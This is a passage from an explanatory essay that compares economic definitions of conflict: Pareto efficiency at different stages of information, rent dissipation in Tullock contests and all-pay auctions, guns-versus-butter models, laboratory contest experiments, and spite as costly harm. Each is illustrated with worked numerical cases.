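The low offer is A's best choice, although it leads to war half the time. If B turns out to be tough, A expects 40 from the war and B expects 45, so both would have preferred a peaceful split such as 53 for A and 47 for B.

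The outcome of the battle also depends on luck. If A wins, it ends up with 90 and would no longer accept 53 instead. But B ends up with −5, so both would have been better off if B had handed over 97 without a fight. The same reasoning applies if B wins, so the war is inefficient ex post either way.

### Three stages and six tests

*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency for decision rules. A decision rule specifies what happens for every combination of the agents' "types", the private facts about each agent, such as B's cost of war. A rule is efficient if no alternative rule makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

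The comparison can take place at three stages. Ex ante, nobody knows their own type, so only averages matter. At the interim stage, each agent knows its own type but not the others', and an improvement has to suit every possible type of each agent. Ex post, all types are known, and an improvement has to work for every combination of them. An ex post improvement is also an improvement at the earlier stages, so a rule that is efficient ex ante is also efficient at the later stages, but the reverse doesn't hold.

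Each of the three tests can be applied against any alternative rule, or only against rules that give agents no reason to lie about their type. The tests restricted in this way are the incentive-constrained versions.

In the example, A's low offer gives A an average of 62.5 and B an average of 30 (45 if B is tough, 15 if weak). Before B learns its type, both would do better with a fixed split of 66 for A and 34 for B. But once B learns it is tough, it would refuse 34, because it expects 45 from war.

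At the interim stage, a rule that gave B 47 if tough and 16 if weak, with no fighting, would be better for both types of B and for A, who would average 68.5. But a weak B would claim to be tough.

No rule that keeps B honest can improve on the low offer for everyone at this stage. Suppose a mediator lets the countries fight with probability $w$ when B reports that it is tough, and never when B reports that it is weak. A tough B needs an average of 45 to take part. A weak B that pretended to be tough would get $45 - 30w$, because it loses 30 more in any war, so the mediator has to give an honest weak B at least that much. War with a tough B wastes 15 and happens with overall probability $w/2$, which leaves A with at most

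$$100 - 7.5w - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(45 + 45 - 30w\big) = 55 + 7.5w.$$

This is highest at $w = 1$, where A gets 62.5, the same as it gets from the low offer. Adding a risk of war with a weak B would only reduce A's payoff. So A's gamble is interim incentive efficient, despite the war.

| Stage | Any alternative rule allowed | Only rules that keep B honest |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Inefficient: 66/34 is better for both | Inefficient if B can bind itself before learning its type, efficient if B can refuse later |
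| Interim | Inefficient: 53/47 with a tough B and 84/16 with a weak one is better for all | Efficient |
| Ex post | Inefficient: 53/47 is better when B is tough | Efficient |

The ex ante result shows how much the timing of commitment matters. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how this timing interacts with private information. Countries may never have a chance to commit before they have private information, because a government usually knows its own costs of war before anyone proposes a treaty.

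The results in the right-hand column also depend on B having no way to prove its costs. If a tough B could prove them, A would offer it 45 and would take silence as a sign of weakness. A would then average 70, and there would be no war. Clifton describes this "unraveling" argument but notes that it can fail, for example when proof would expose a vulnerability. In such cases, AI systems might let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what is needed for a bargain. Better methods of proof can therefore make an unavoidable loss avoidable, even with the agents' motives unchanged.

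### Losses that no rule could avoid

In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) works through a similar problem in trade. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its owner and 20 or 100 to a potential buyer. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own. Both could benefit from a sale unless the owner values the object at 80 and the buyer at 20.

Suppose a mediator asks both traders for their values and sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, an owner who values the object at 0 expects a profit of 30 from telling the truth and 45 from claiming that it is worth 80. To keep the traders honest, the mediator has to block some worthwhile sales. The best plan blocks one in six of the sales in which only one trader is eager to deal, so the overall chance of missing a worthwhile sale is 1/12. Myerson shows that this chance is no lower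 under any other plan that keeps the traders honest, or in any equilibrium in which they lie.

Each trader makes an average profit of 16.67 under this plan, but owners with a value of 80 and buyers with a value of 20 make nothing. A second plan gives these reluctant traders an average profit of 5 by offering them better prices and blocking half of their sales instead of a sixth. The average profit across all traders falls to 15, so the second plan isn't ex ante efficient. It also misses a third of all worthwhile sales, but it is still interim incentive efficient because no other honest plan is better for every type.

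The loss also depends on who owned the object first. If the person who values it at 20 or 100 owned it instead, a mediator could propose a price of 50. The two would trade if both accepted, and the object would always go to whoever valued it more. So missed deals don't measure how difficult the traders are, because the same two people would miss none if they swapped roles.

Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of an incentive-efficient rule that everyone affected might vote to replace. This is possible because the efficiency test covers every type an agent might have been, but only the actual types vote. They call a rule durable if it can survive such a vote, and prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

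### A coin toss that wastes nothing

The tests can also disagree the other way. Suppose two people toss a coin and the winner gets 100 dollars. Either result is efficient ex post, because no other division of the money would give both people at least as much.

If both are risk-averse, however, they would have preferred to split the money. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive. A sure 50 gives each a utility of about 7.1, but the coin toss gives an expected utility of only 5, the average of 10 and 0. A sure 25 would also give 5, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than 25. The toss is therefore inefficient ex ante, although an observer looking only at the money afterwards would see no loss.

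The ex ante test counts the match (case 1) as a conflict if the two players are risk-averse and can agree beforehand to share the prize. That is hard to accept if the definition is meant to exclude fair competition. The ex post test handles the match better, but it does not count the anxiety of people whose livelihoods depend on a gamble they would rather not have taken.

### When both sides expect to win

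So far the agents have agreed about the odds. Suppose instead that each country in the war (case 3) believes it would win with probability 0.8. Each then expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting. No split of the 100 gives both that much, so Fearon's bargaining range disappears. Both countries expect more from war than from an even split, although the war will destroy 20 whoever wins.

They can't both be right, which raises the question of whether their agreement that war is the better option should carry any weight. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement of this kind shouldn't. He calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

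In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. They disagree about both what will happen and what would be good, and they all support the bridge only because these disagreements cancel out. The confident countries are in the same position, since each wants the territory for itself and thinks the other will lose. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

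Mongin argues that an outside observer needs a reason to endorse what people prefer, and that their preferences alone aren't one. If the observer can rely only on the people's own reasons, and these conflict, the observer has no basis for endorsing the preference they share.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a similar objection by comparing two mathematically identical exchanges. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether the price of oil will exceed 100 dollars a barrel in a year. Ann puts the probability at 2/3 and Bill at 1/3, so both expect to gain. There is no reason to talk Alice and Bob out of their trade, but Ann and Bill can't both have the right probability.

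Gilboa and colleagues accept some trades between people who disagree. In another example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own million dollars. An investor thinks the chance is 30% but will put up the money for half the profit. They would still make the deal if both believed the chance was 90%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

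They therefore propose a stricter criterion. One option "No-Betting-Pareto dominates" another if everyone with a stake in the choice prefers it and there is a single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The war fails the second condition when compared with an even split. If A's true chance of winning is $p$, A prefers war only if $100p - 10 > 50$, or $p > 0.6$, while B prefers war only if $p < 0.4$.

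In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose an even stricter condition, in which everyone must prefer the option under each person's beliefs. The war also fails this condition. However, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the original criterion may be too narrow for people who don't assign precise probabilities.

One could reply that a subjective probability is only a way to describe someone's choices, so Ann's bet needs no more justification than Alice's taste for apples. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but find it unhelpful in practice. They quote Aumann's observation that we can sensibly ask experts for advice on probabilities, but not on what our tastes should be.

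But neither objection shows that the war is a conflict. Under the no-betting criterion, war doesn't count as an improvement on an even split, but neither does the split count as an improvement on war, because both countries still prefer to fight. Mongin likewise says that when unanimity is spurious, the observer need not hold the opposite preference.

If we use the same odds to calculate both countries' expected payoffs from war, the payoffs add up to 80, whatever A's true chance of winning is. Dividing the territory in proportion to the true odds would give each country 10 more than war would. So an observer who has no idea who would win can still tell that the war wastes 20, but not which split the countries should have chosen.

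### Simulated conflict and indivisible stakes

If the countries can't divide the territory, they can still avoid the cost of fighting by simulating the war, as in the example Clifton adapts from Powell. The whole territory goes to the winner of a simulation that both countries trust, and each country has the same chance of winning as it would in the war. In case 3, this raises each country's expected payoff from 40 to 50.

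Clifton's example assumes that the countries agree about the odds. If they are overconfident but willing to accept the simulator's estimate, learning that the odds are even would end their disagreement. Even if they kept their beliefs, each might agree to a simulation because it expected to win with probability 0.8. Each would then value the simulation at 80 and the war at 70. But if the simulator's operators announced beforehand that the draw would be a fair coin toss, two countries that still believed they were stronger would value the simulation at only 50 and prefer to fight.

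The lottery still requires both sides to commit to honouring the result. In case 3, the loser would have nothing but could expect 40 from a war, so it will keep its promise only if breaking it would lose it more than 40, for instance through a forfeited deposit. An agreement that both sides want before the lottery can therefore fail after it, even though neither side has learned anything about the other's strength.

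If the countries can't commit to a lottery, their only peaceful options are to give the territory to one side or the other. Clifton claims that fighting is then not inefficient for the parties. This is true before the battle, since a country that expects 40 from war prefers that to getting nothing. But if we judge by the battle's result, the claim doesn't fit his own ex post definition. If A wins, the countries get 90 and −10, and both would have been better off if B had conceded, for payoffs of 100 and 0.

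B could have known that only if it had known it would lose. Clifton's claim is therefore best understood as a claim about the countries' choices, given their options and the odds they faced, and it doesn't show that the fighting wasted nothing.

### Scoring a decision and scoring an event

A researcher scoring an event, such as a war, should use the ex post test. It identifies what the parties lost compared with a peaceful result, including losses that nobody could have foreseen. It can also use information that no single party had.

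Mongin shows why this matters with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and then replace it. Someone who draws a white ball will think it likely that only one of the two balls drawn was white. If both people say this, an observer can infer that both drew white, although each of them thinks this unlikely. Similarly, a historian with access to both countries' archives may know that a settlement was possible, although neither government knew it at the time.

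Scoring a decision in hindsight is unfair, however. Suppose two copies of A both offer B 15, and one meets a weak B while the other meets a tough one. Only the second ends up at war, but they made the same choice and should get the same score. The score should depend on the options and evidence available at the time. This means judging the decision at the interim stage, because A has to act without knowing B's type. An overconfident agent should be judged by the odds its evidence supported, because otherwise it could excuse any war by being sure of victory.

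Passing the interim test doesn't make A peaceful, since A accepted a 50% chance of war for an average gain of 7.5. A researcher can learn more by varying the odds. If B is weak with probability $q$, the low offer gives A $85q + 40(1-q)$, which exceeds the 55 A gets from the safe offer of 45 only if $q$ is above 1/3. Below that point, a selfish, risk-neutral agent should switch to the safe offer.

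An agent that makes the low offer when $q$ is 0.3 gives up 1.5 on average and causes a war 70% of the time. It may be overconfident or like taking risks. Spite could also explain the choice, because the safe offer would give a weak B 30 more than the low offer. With a spite weight of 0.5, the switching point falls to 1/4. The researcher could separate these explanations by asking the agent to estimate $q$ and by offering it gambles with the same odds that don't affect anyone else's payoff.

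## Conflict as resources spent on taking rather than making

So far we have taken it as given that fighting costs each country 10 in the war (case 3). Contest theory, a branch of economics, treats this cost as something the rivals choose. Each decides how much to spend trying to win a prize that the spending doesn't enlarge. Economists who use the theory count the spending itself as conflict, even if there is no violence.

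In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) count an interaction as conflict if each side pays for inputs, such as weapons or legal advice, that work against the other side's. When two litigants both hire better lawyers, much of the extra spending cancels out and the sum in dispute stays the same, whereas two farmers who both put more labour into a shared field get a bigger harvest.

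### The Tullock contest

A contest success function gives each rival's chance of winning for every combination of efforts. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through favours such as monopoly licences instead of through production. If $n$ rivals spend $x_1, \dots, x_n$, rival $i$ wins with probability

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{x_1^r + \dots + x_n^r}.$$

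The exponent $r$ measures how decisive spending is. At $r = 1$ the contest works like a raffle, in which someone who buys a third of the tickets has a one-third chance of winning. For a prize worth $V$, rival $i$'s expected payoff is $p_i V - x_i$.

Each rival should keep spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit:

$$\frac{r\,x_i^{r-1}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j^r}{\big(\sum_j x_j^r\big)^2}\,V = 1.$$

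If all the rivals spend the same amount $x$, the left side simplifies to $r(n-1)V/(n^2x)$, so

$$x = \frac{r(n-1)}{n^2}V.$$

Together they spend $n$ times this, so rent dissipation, the share of the prize they use up, is $r(n-1)/n$. The table gives examples for a prize of 100.

| Rivals | $r$ | Each spends | Rent dissipation | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
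| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 1 |

The first row reproduces the war in case 3. In the second row, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, although neither can do better by changing only its own spending. A rival that raised its spending from 25 to 30 would win 55% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 24.5.

Ten rivals together waste more than two do, but each spends less. A researcher comparing agents by how much they spend would therefore have to give them the same number of rivals, the same prize, and the same $r$.

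The formula holds only if nobody would rather drop out, which requires $r \leq n/(n-1)$. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) derives expected payoffs with the same threshold. With two rivals and $r = 3$, each would spend 75 under the formula for an even chance of winning 100. Each would lose 25 on average, so each would do better by spending nothing.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, show that an equilibrium still exists in such cases, but that the rivals choose their spending at random. They also prove, contrary to what some earlier writers had conjectured, that in equilibrium the rivals never spend more on average than the prize is worth, because a rival can always guarantee itself a payoff of zero by staying out.

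### The all-pay auction

As $r$ grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins but the losers pay their bids too. With two bidders and a prize of 100, a rival who could predict a bid would bid slightly more, so in equilibrium each bidder picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 60 then wins 60% of the time, for an expected payoff of 60 − 60 = 0, and every other bid in this range also has an expected payoff of 0.

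Each bidder pays 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize. In half of these auctions, the two bids add up to more than 100. Whether the bidders overspend therefore depends on whether we judge before or after they bid.

Researchers have to measure what rivals spend on a contest directly, because they can't reliably infer it from the value of the prize, such as a monopoly licence. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, one school of thought in the 1970s, associated with Richard Posner, held that rivals together always spend exactly what the prize is worth. In the second row of the table, that rule overstates the waste by a factor of two. Spending also depends on the order of play. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that a few rivals who move one after another can spend almost as much as the prize is worth,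 while *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals in a best-of-three or similar series always spend less than that.

### Guns or butter

In these contests the prize exists before anybody competes for it. In the late 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer instead modelled rivals who also produce what they fight over, and Stergios Skaperdas developed the idea in the 1990s. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had published a similar model in 1954, but it had no discernible impact, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Economics of Conflict* (2006).

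Suppose two countries each have 100 units of labour to divide between guns and butter. Their butter goes into a common pool, and they use the guns to fight a Tullock contest, whose winner takes the whole pool. Making another gun improves a country's odds but shrinks the pool. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each country puts a share $r/(r+1)$ of its labour into guns, where $r$ is the contest's exponent (they write it as $m$). At $r = 1$ this share is half, so together the countries make 100 units of butter instead of 200, and each expects 50 when it could have had 100.

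A country can arm heavily without being especially aggressive. If one country has 140 units of labour and the other 60, each makes 50 guns and again expects 50 units of butter. The poorer country puts 83% of its labour into guns and the richer one 36%. Hirshleifer called this levelling the paradox of power, and attributed it to a poorer side gaining relatively more from taking than from making.

Productivity has a similar effect. Suppose the countries have equal labour, but one makes four times as much butter per unit of labour. The more productive country gives up four times as much butter for each gun, so it makes half as many guns as its rival and has a one-in-three chance of winning. If we scored the countries by their arms, the less productive one would look twice as conflict-prone, even though both only want to get as much butter as they can.

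### Armed peace

Two countries with equal armies usually have good reason not to use them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a second stage in which the countries, having made their guns, can divide the butter in proportion to their chances of winning or go to war. War destroys part of the butter, say a fifth. With 100 units of labour each and $r = 1$, the results are:

| Outcome | Guns made by each | Butter each expects |
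|---|---|---|
| No arms | 0 | 100 |
| Armed peace | 50 | 50 |
| War | 50 | 40 |

The countries make as many guns when they expect a settlement as when they expect war, because guns determine each side's share either way. Avoiding war saves each country 10, but each has already spent 50 on guns. If we count only breakdowns in bargaining as conflict, armed peace is a success. Skaperdas and Vaidya count it as conflict because the countries use resources against each other whether or not a battle follows.

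This seems right about the losses. Both countries could have had twice as much butter, so armed peace is also below the Pareto frontier if a binding agreement to disarm was feasible. It is efficient only if we take the guns as given and ask what the countries should do next.

But the spending is the same in the last two rows of the table, so a measure based only on spending gives armed peace and war the same score. To tell them apart, we would also have to count the butter that war destroys and, in a real war, the people it kills.

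How much countries arm also depends on how they expect to divide things. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider a rule under which each side gets what it would expect from war plus half of what they save by not fighting. In the example, guns then affect only the division of the butter that would survive a war, so each country makes about 44 guns instead of 50 and ends up with about 56 units of butter. The same two countries would look less prone to conflict because they used a different rule for dividing the butter.

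Armed peace is expensive. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate that governments spent over 2 trillion dollars on their armed forces in 2023, about 2.3% of world output. They argue that the costs of conflict far exceed the waste caused by taxes, which they put at 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP. Military spending alone falls within that range, so their argument depends on adding the costs of wars, crime and other conflict.

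### The level of conflict in a society

In *Conflict and Distribution*, Esteban and Ray (1999) apply the same idea to whole societies. Each group in their model prefers a different outcome, such as its religion's dominance or its party's programme, and spends resources to make that outcome more likely. A group's chance of success is its share of the total spending. Esteban and Ray use the total spending in equilibrium as their measure of conflict.

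They found that conflict peaks when a population is split into two groups of equal size. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each member of the winning group and nothing to anybody else, and supplying $e$ units of effort lowers a person's payoff by $e^2/2$. With $G$ equal groups, their equilibrium condition gives an effort of $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ per person, which is 0.50 for two groups, 0.47 for three and 0.30 for ten.

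The Tullock contest gave the opposite result because each additional rival brought additional resources. Here, a fixed population splits into smaller groups, so an extra unit of effort from each member of a group changes the odds less.

These results are useful for comparing societies. *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (Ray and Esteban, 2011) relates the equilibrium level of conflict to a combination of three standard statistics: income inequality, the number and size of groups, and polarization. But these statistics describe how the population is divided, not how its members behave, so, like Axelrod's measure of conflict of interest, they can't show that one group is more hostile than another would be in its place.

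The total also measures lobbying and civil war on the same scale, although a million dollars spent on lawyers has very different consequences from a million spent on rifles. Esteban and Ray assume that members of a group act together rather than leaving the work to others. A society with badly organised groups would therefore have less conflict than the model predicts, however much those groups disliked one another.

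### Contests in the laboratory

Experimenters usually run the raffle version of the Tullock contest. Each participant receives some money and decides how much of it to spend on the chance of winning a prize, and nobody gets their spending back. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports his earlier finding that average spending across 30 such experiments was 72% above the equilibrium prediction. In one of his datasets, almost 80% of participants spent more than predicted.

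With two rivals and a prize of 100, an excess of 72% would mean each spends 43 instead of 25, so together they would use up 86% of the prize instead of half. With three or more rivals, the same excess would push their total spending above the value of the prize. In some experiments, participants did lose money on average.

The model predicts changes in spending better than it predicts the amount spent. According to Sheremeta, participants together spend more when the prize is larger or there are more participants, and less when luck matters more or one side is much stronger. So the model is still useful for predicting which situations produce more conflict, even though people spend more than it predicts in all of them.

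One proposed explanation for overspending is that people enjoy winning. To test this, Sheremeta had participants compete for a prize and also in a contest with no prize, where any spending was a pure loss. Those who spent money just to be the winner also spent more when there was a prize. In *Contests with network-based externalities*, Boosey and Brown also found considerable overspending in an experiment where a win could help or hurt some of the losers. They suggest that some participants enjoy winning more than others.

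Another explanation is that people care about doing better than their rivals. In a two-person raffle for 100, a spite weight of $s$ raises each player's equilibrium spending from 25 to $25(1+s)$, because each gains both from winning the prize and from the other not getting it. Spending of 43 could therefore come from a spite weight of 0.72, or from selfish players who valued the experience of winning at 72 beyond the prize itself.

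A contest without a prize can separate the two explanations. With nothing to deny the other player, a spiteful player should spend nothing, while players who valued winning at 72 would each spend 18. Varying the size of the prize should also help, because spite increases spending by the same proportion at every prize, while a fixed value on winning matters most when the prize is small. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites an experiment by Morgan and colleagues in which participants' spending often exceeded the prize, particularly when it was small, as would be expected if they valued winning itself.

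Mistakes could also contribute to overspending. Sheremeta found that impulsive people, as measured by a test of whether they check an intuitive answer, spend more. Overconfidence may also contribute, and *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) cites evidence that high-status lobbyists in Washington tend to overrate their own success. None of these causes requires ill will, but group contests may be different. Participants overspend even more in them, and some researchers attribute this partly to hostility towards the other group.

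### Productive and unproductive rivalry

Contest theory also describes many activities that few people would call conflict. Runners train to beat each other, firms race to patent the same drug, and shops advertise to win each other's customers. Skaperdas and Vaidya accept that sport and competition for promotion meet their definition. They therefore add a narrower category, "pure conflict", in which the effort benefits no third parties. This excludes sport, because spectators enjoy a harder-fought match, and competition for promotion, because the employer gets more work done.

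Other economists have made similar distinctions. William Baumol argued in 1990 that a society's rules determine which activities reward entrepreneurs most, and therefore whether they invent things, seek political favours or wage private wars. He called these uses of their talents productive, unproductive and destructive. In the early 1980s Jagdish Bhagwati wrote of "directly unproductive" activities, which earn somebody an income without producing anything that people consume, such as lobbying for a tariff or smuggling goods past one. He added that such activities can do good indirectly, for instance when lobbyists get a harmful tariff abolished.

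Rent dissipation equals avoidable welfare loss only under certain conditions. If rivals spend a total of $X$ competing for a prize fixed at $V$, and nobody else benefits, they end up with $V - X$ between them. They would have had $V$ if they had agreed to spend nothing and held a fair lottery. The avoidable loss is therefore exactly $X$, provided they could have made that agreement binding. Otherwise, a rival could win the whole prize by spending a penny while the others spent nothing.

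Suppose instead that every unit of spending brings outsiders a benefit of $b$. The total loss is then $(1-b)X$. If two firms spend 25 each on a patent race and each unit of research is worth 0.6 to patients, the firms dissipate 50 but society loses 20. If each unit is worth 2, ending the race would make society worse off, unless someone could obtain the same discoveries more cheaply. Military research led to the internet, but Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that governments would probably have got more for their money by funding civilian research directly.

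The two measures also differ if the spending is a transfer. If the rivals each pay their 25 as a bribe to an official, they lose 50 between them, half the value of the prize, but the official gains the same amount. The bribery may do great harm to the public, but the sum of the bribes doesn't measure that harm.

They are also unequal when effort enlarges the prize. *The theory of contests* describes workers whose labour determines both how much they produce together and how they share it. Two fishing fleets on a lake are in a similar position. Suppose they spend $X$ on fishing and catch $20\sqrt{X}$ in total, and each fleet's share of the catch equals its share of the spending. Each fleet then fishes more than is best for the two together, because part of what it catches would otherwise have gone to the other.

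| | Total spent on fishing | Catch | Net gain | Spending as a share of the catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint plan | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Equilibrium | 225 | 300 | 75 | 75% |

The fleets spend three-quarters of the value of their catch, but they would spend half even under the best plan. The avoidable loss is 25, much less than the 225 they spend. If we counted the whole 225 as conflict, we would include the ordinary cost of catching fish.

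It can be hard to tell what others gain from a contest. Lawyers may help a court find the truth or obscure it with paperwork, and advertising may inform people or mislead them. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate that persuasion, broadly defined, made up as much as 30% of the US economy in 2012, but they don't claim to know how much of it benefits anyone outside the contest.

Pure conflict therefore excludes some kinds of competition, but we can tell which only if we know what they are worth to outsiders. It excludes the price cut (case 7), which passes money to customers, and the match (case 1), where the players give up nothing by trying to win. But if the players each spent 25 on coaching and nobody watched, the match would count as pure conflict. The burned money (case 5) doesn't count, because the actor spends 1 without trying to win anything.

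Under this definition, purely self-interested agents can be in conflict. Skaperdas and Vaidya say that conflict in their sense follows from self-interest, and the 25 that each rival spends in a two-person raffle is what a selfish agent would choose. A researcher could learn something about an agent's attitude to others by checking whether it spends more than would maximise its own payoff.

Suppose an agent knows that its rival will spend 43 for a prize of 100. The agent's expected payoff is highest, at 12, if it spends about 23. If it matches the rival's 43 instead, its expected payoff falls by 5, to 7, and the rival's falls by 16, from about 23 to 7. The agent may simply enjoy winning, so the researcher should also measure what it spends when there is no prize.

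## Conflict as harm that costs the one who inflicts it

In the raffle, an agent that spends 43 instead of 23 lowers its own payoff by about 5 and its rival's by about 16. Some researchers define conflict as costly harm of this kind, in which an agent's act lowers both its own payoff and another agent's, compared with an alternative it could have chosen. This definition applies to one agent's act rather than to the outcome that all the agents produce together.

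### The biologists' table

Evolutionary biologists sort social behaviour by its effect on the individual that acts and on the individual it affects. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, give the standard table, which goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton:

| | The other gains | The other loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **The actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

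Hamilton named selfishness and altruism in 1964 and spite in 1970. Gains and losses here are changes in the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. West and colleagues count these changes over the actor's whole life and in absolute terms, so an actor does not gain merely by doing better than a neighbour.

Some versions of the table define spite more broadly. *Altruism* (Foster, 2008) includes harm that costs the actor nothing. That would cover the vandal who destroys a stranger's money at no cost to himself, whom the stricter definition excludes. But costless harm is weak evidence of hostility, because a selfish agent has no reason to avoid it and might do it at random.

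### The price of harm

Suppose an agent can pay $k$ to destroy $d$ of somebody else's money. With a spite weight of $s$, its utility changes by

$$-k + sd,$$

so it pays only if $s > k/d$. This is where the threshold of 1/5 for the burned money (case 5) comes from.

A single decision shows only which side of the threshold the agent is on. A researcher can narrow the range of possible spite weights by changing the price. If someone pays 1 to destroy 5 but refuses to pay 2, their spite weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

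The formula also implies that people will destroy either everything or nothing. If every unit of destruction costs the same, an agent willing to pay for the first unit should also be willing to pay for the last. People who destroy only part of a stranger's money must want something other than to maximize the stranger's loss.

### The cases

The table compares each act with an alternative and classifies it by the payoffs alone.

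| Case | Act and alternative | Actor | Other | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The match | Winning instead of losing | +10 | −10 | Selfishness |
| 2. The Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting instead of cooperating, when the other cooperates | +2 | −3 | Selfishness |
| | The same, when the other defects | +1 | −4 | Selfishness |
| 3. The war | Fighting instead of giving up the territory | +40 | −60 | Selfishness |
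| | Fighting instead of splitting it equally | −10 | −10 | Spite |
| 4. The surrender | Threatening instead of splitting it equally | +50 | −50 | Selfishness |
| 5. The burned money | Burning instead of doing nothing | −1 | −5 | Spite |
| 6. The fine | Fining instead of doing nothing | −1 | −3 | Spite |
| 7. The price cut | Cutting the price instead of doing nothing | +4 | −4 | Selfishness |

The definition separates conflict from self-interest well. It excludes the match, the price cut, defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ruined fishery. The fine counts as conflict only because the table leaves out any later contributions from the free-rider.

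The definition also excludes profitable wars. Suppose country B holds all of a territory worth 100, and country A attacks with an 80% chance of winning it. Fighting lowers each country's payoff by 10. A's expected payoff rises from 0 to 70, while B's falls from 100 to 10. The attack destroys 20 in total and is plainly an act of war, but it belongs in the same cell as the price cut. Robbery and successful extortion belong there too. A researcher who relied on costly harm alone would record no conflict for an agent that robbed everyone it met, as long as the robberies were profitable.

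However, costly harm is much easier to attribute to a particular agent than a loss below the Pareto frontier. The stranger in case 5 does nothing, so only the actor can be responsible for the loss. Two agents can be compared directly if they face the same passive stranger and would each give up the same amount to harm the stranger.

### Costly compared with what

The war appears twice in the table because its class depends on the alternative to fighting. A country can't bring about an equal split alone, but it can offer one. If it knows that its rival would accept the offer and keep to it, fighting leaves it 10 worse off. The same is true of A's war of conquest. If B would hand over 80 to avoid an invasion, invading anyway leaves A and B each 10 worse off.

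The alternatives should therefore be acts the agent can choose by itself, together with the responses it has good reason to expect. If they also included outcomes that require the other side to change its behaviour independently, mutual defection would count as costly harm, because each player could have had 3 instead of 1. The definition would then no longer distinguish hostility from self-interest.

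The result also depends on when we add up the gains and losses. In predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss to drive out a rival and then raises its prices. Suppose the firm loses 10 in the first year, its rival loses 10 and closes, and the firm then earns an extra 6 a year for three years. After one year, both firms have lost 10 and the price cut looks like spite. After four years, the firm is 8 ahead and the cut looks selfish.

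West and colleagues' lifetime rule supports the second answer, which also fits the firm's motive better. But nobody can observe every later consequence of an act, and almost any harm might eventually bring a net benefit to the agent who inflicts it, through a reputation for ruthlessness. Plans can also fail. If the rival survives, the firm never recovers its 10, even though it acted for profit and not out of spite. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by making the encounter anonymous and final, so the participant has nothing to gain later.

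### Harmful compared with what

Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a plan that earns 1 for itself and 5 for a stranger, or carry out a second plan that earns 2 for itself and 10 for the stranger. If it chooses the first plan, both get less than they could have had. Under the definition as stated, this is costly harm, even though the stranger is 5 better off than if the agent had done nothing. The definition therefore needs a separate baseline for harm.

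Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed one in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), a paper on how to build AI systems that avoid hurting people. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as a doctor giving no treatment. If $x$ is what the other agent received and $x_0$ is what it would have received under the default, the expected harm is the average of

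$$\max(0,\; x_0 - x).$$

If the default is doing nothing, the inferior plan harms nobody and burning the money does harm worth 5.

In this formula, possible gains do not cancel possible losses. Suppose someone pays 1 to replace a stranger's guaranteed payoff of 5 with a coin toss that yields 10 or nothing. The stranger's average payoff is still 5, but the expected harm is 2.5 because there is an even chance of losing 5. A fixed spite weight can't explain why anyone would pay for this, since it applies only to the stranger's average payoff. The act therefore counts as costly harm if we measure harm by possible losses, but not if we measure it by the change in average payoff.

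Measuring harm against a default action gives an odd result when someone else would have done the same damage. If a second vandal would have destroyed the stranger's 5 anyway, the stranger loses nothing compared with the default, so the first vandal counts as having done no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, 2022) instead requires that the act caused a worse outcome than another act would have, and that the victim ended up below a default level of utility. Its definition of causation allows for backup causes, so on this account the first vandal did harm the stranger.

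Someone still has to choose the default level. An employer who withholds a bonus harms the worker if the default includes the bonus, but not if it includes only the basic wage. Bargaining theory also lacked a way to choose the default when we tried to separate extortion from legitimate threats. In case 5 the choice is easy, because the stranger already owns the money and the actor can leave it alone.

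### Paying to destroy money

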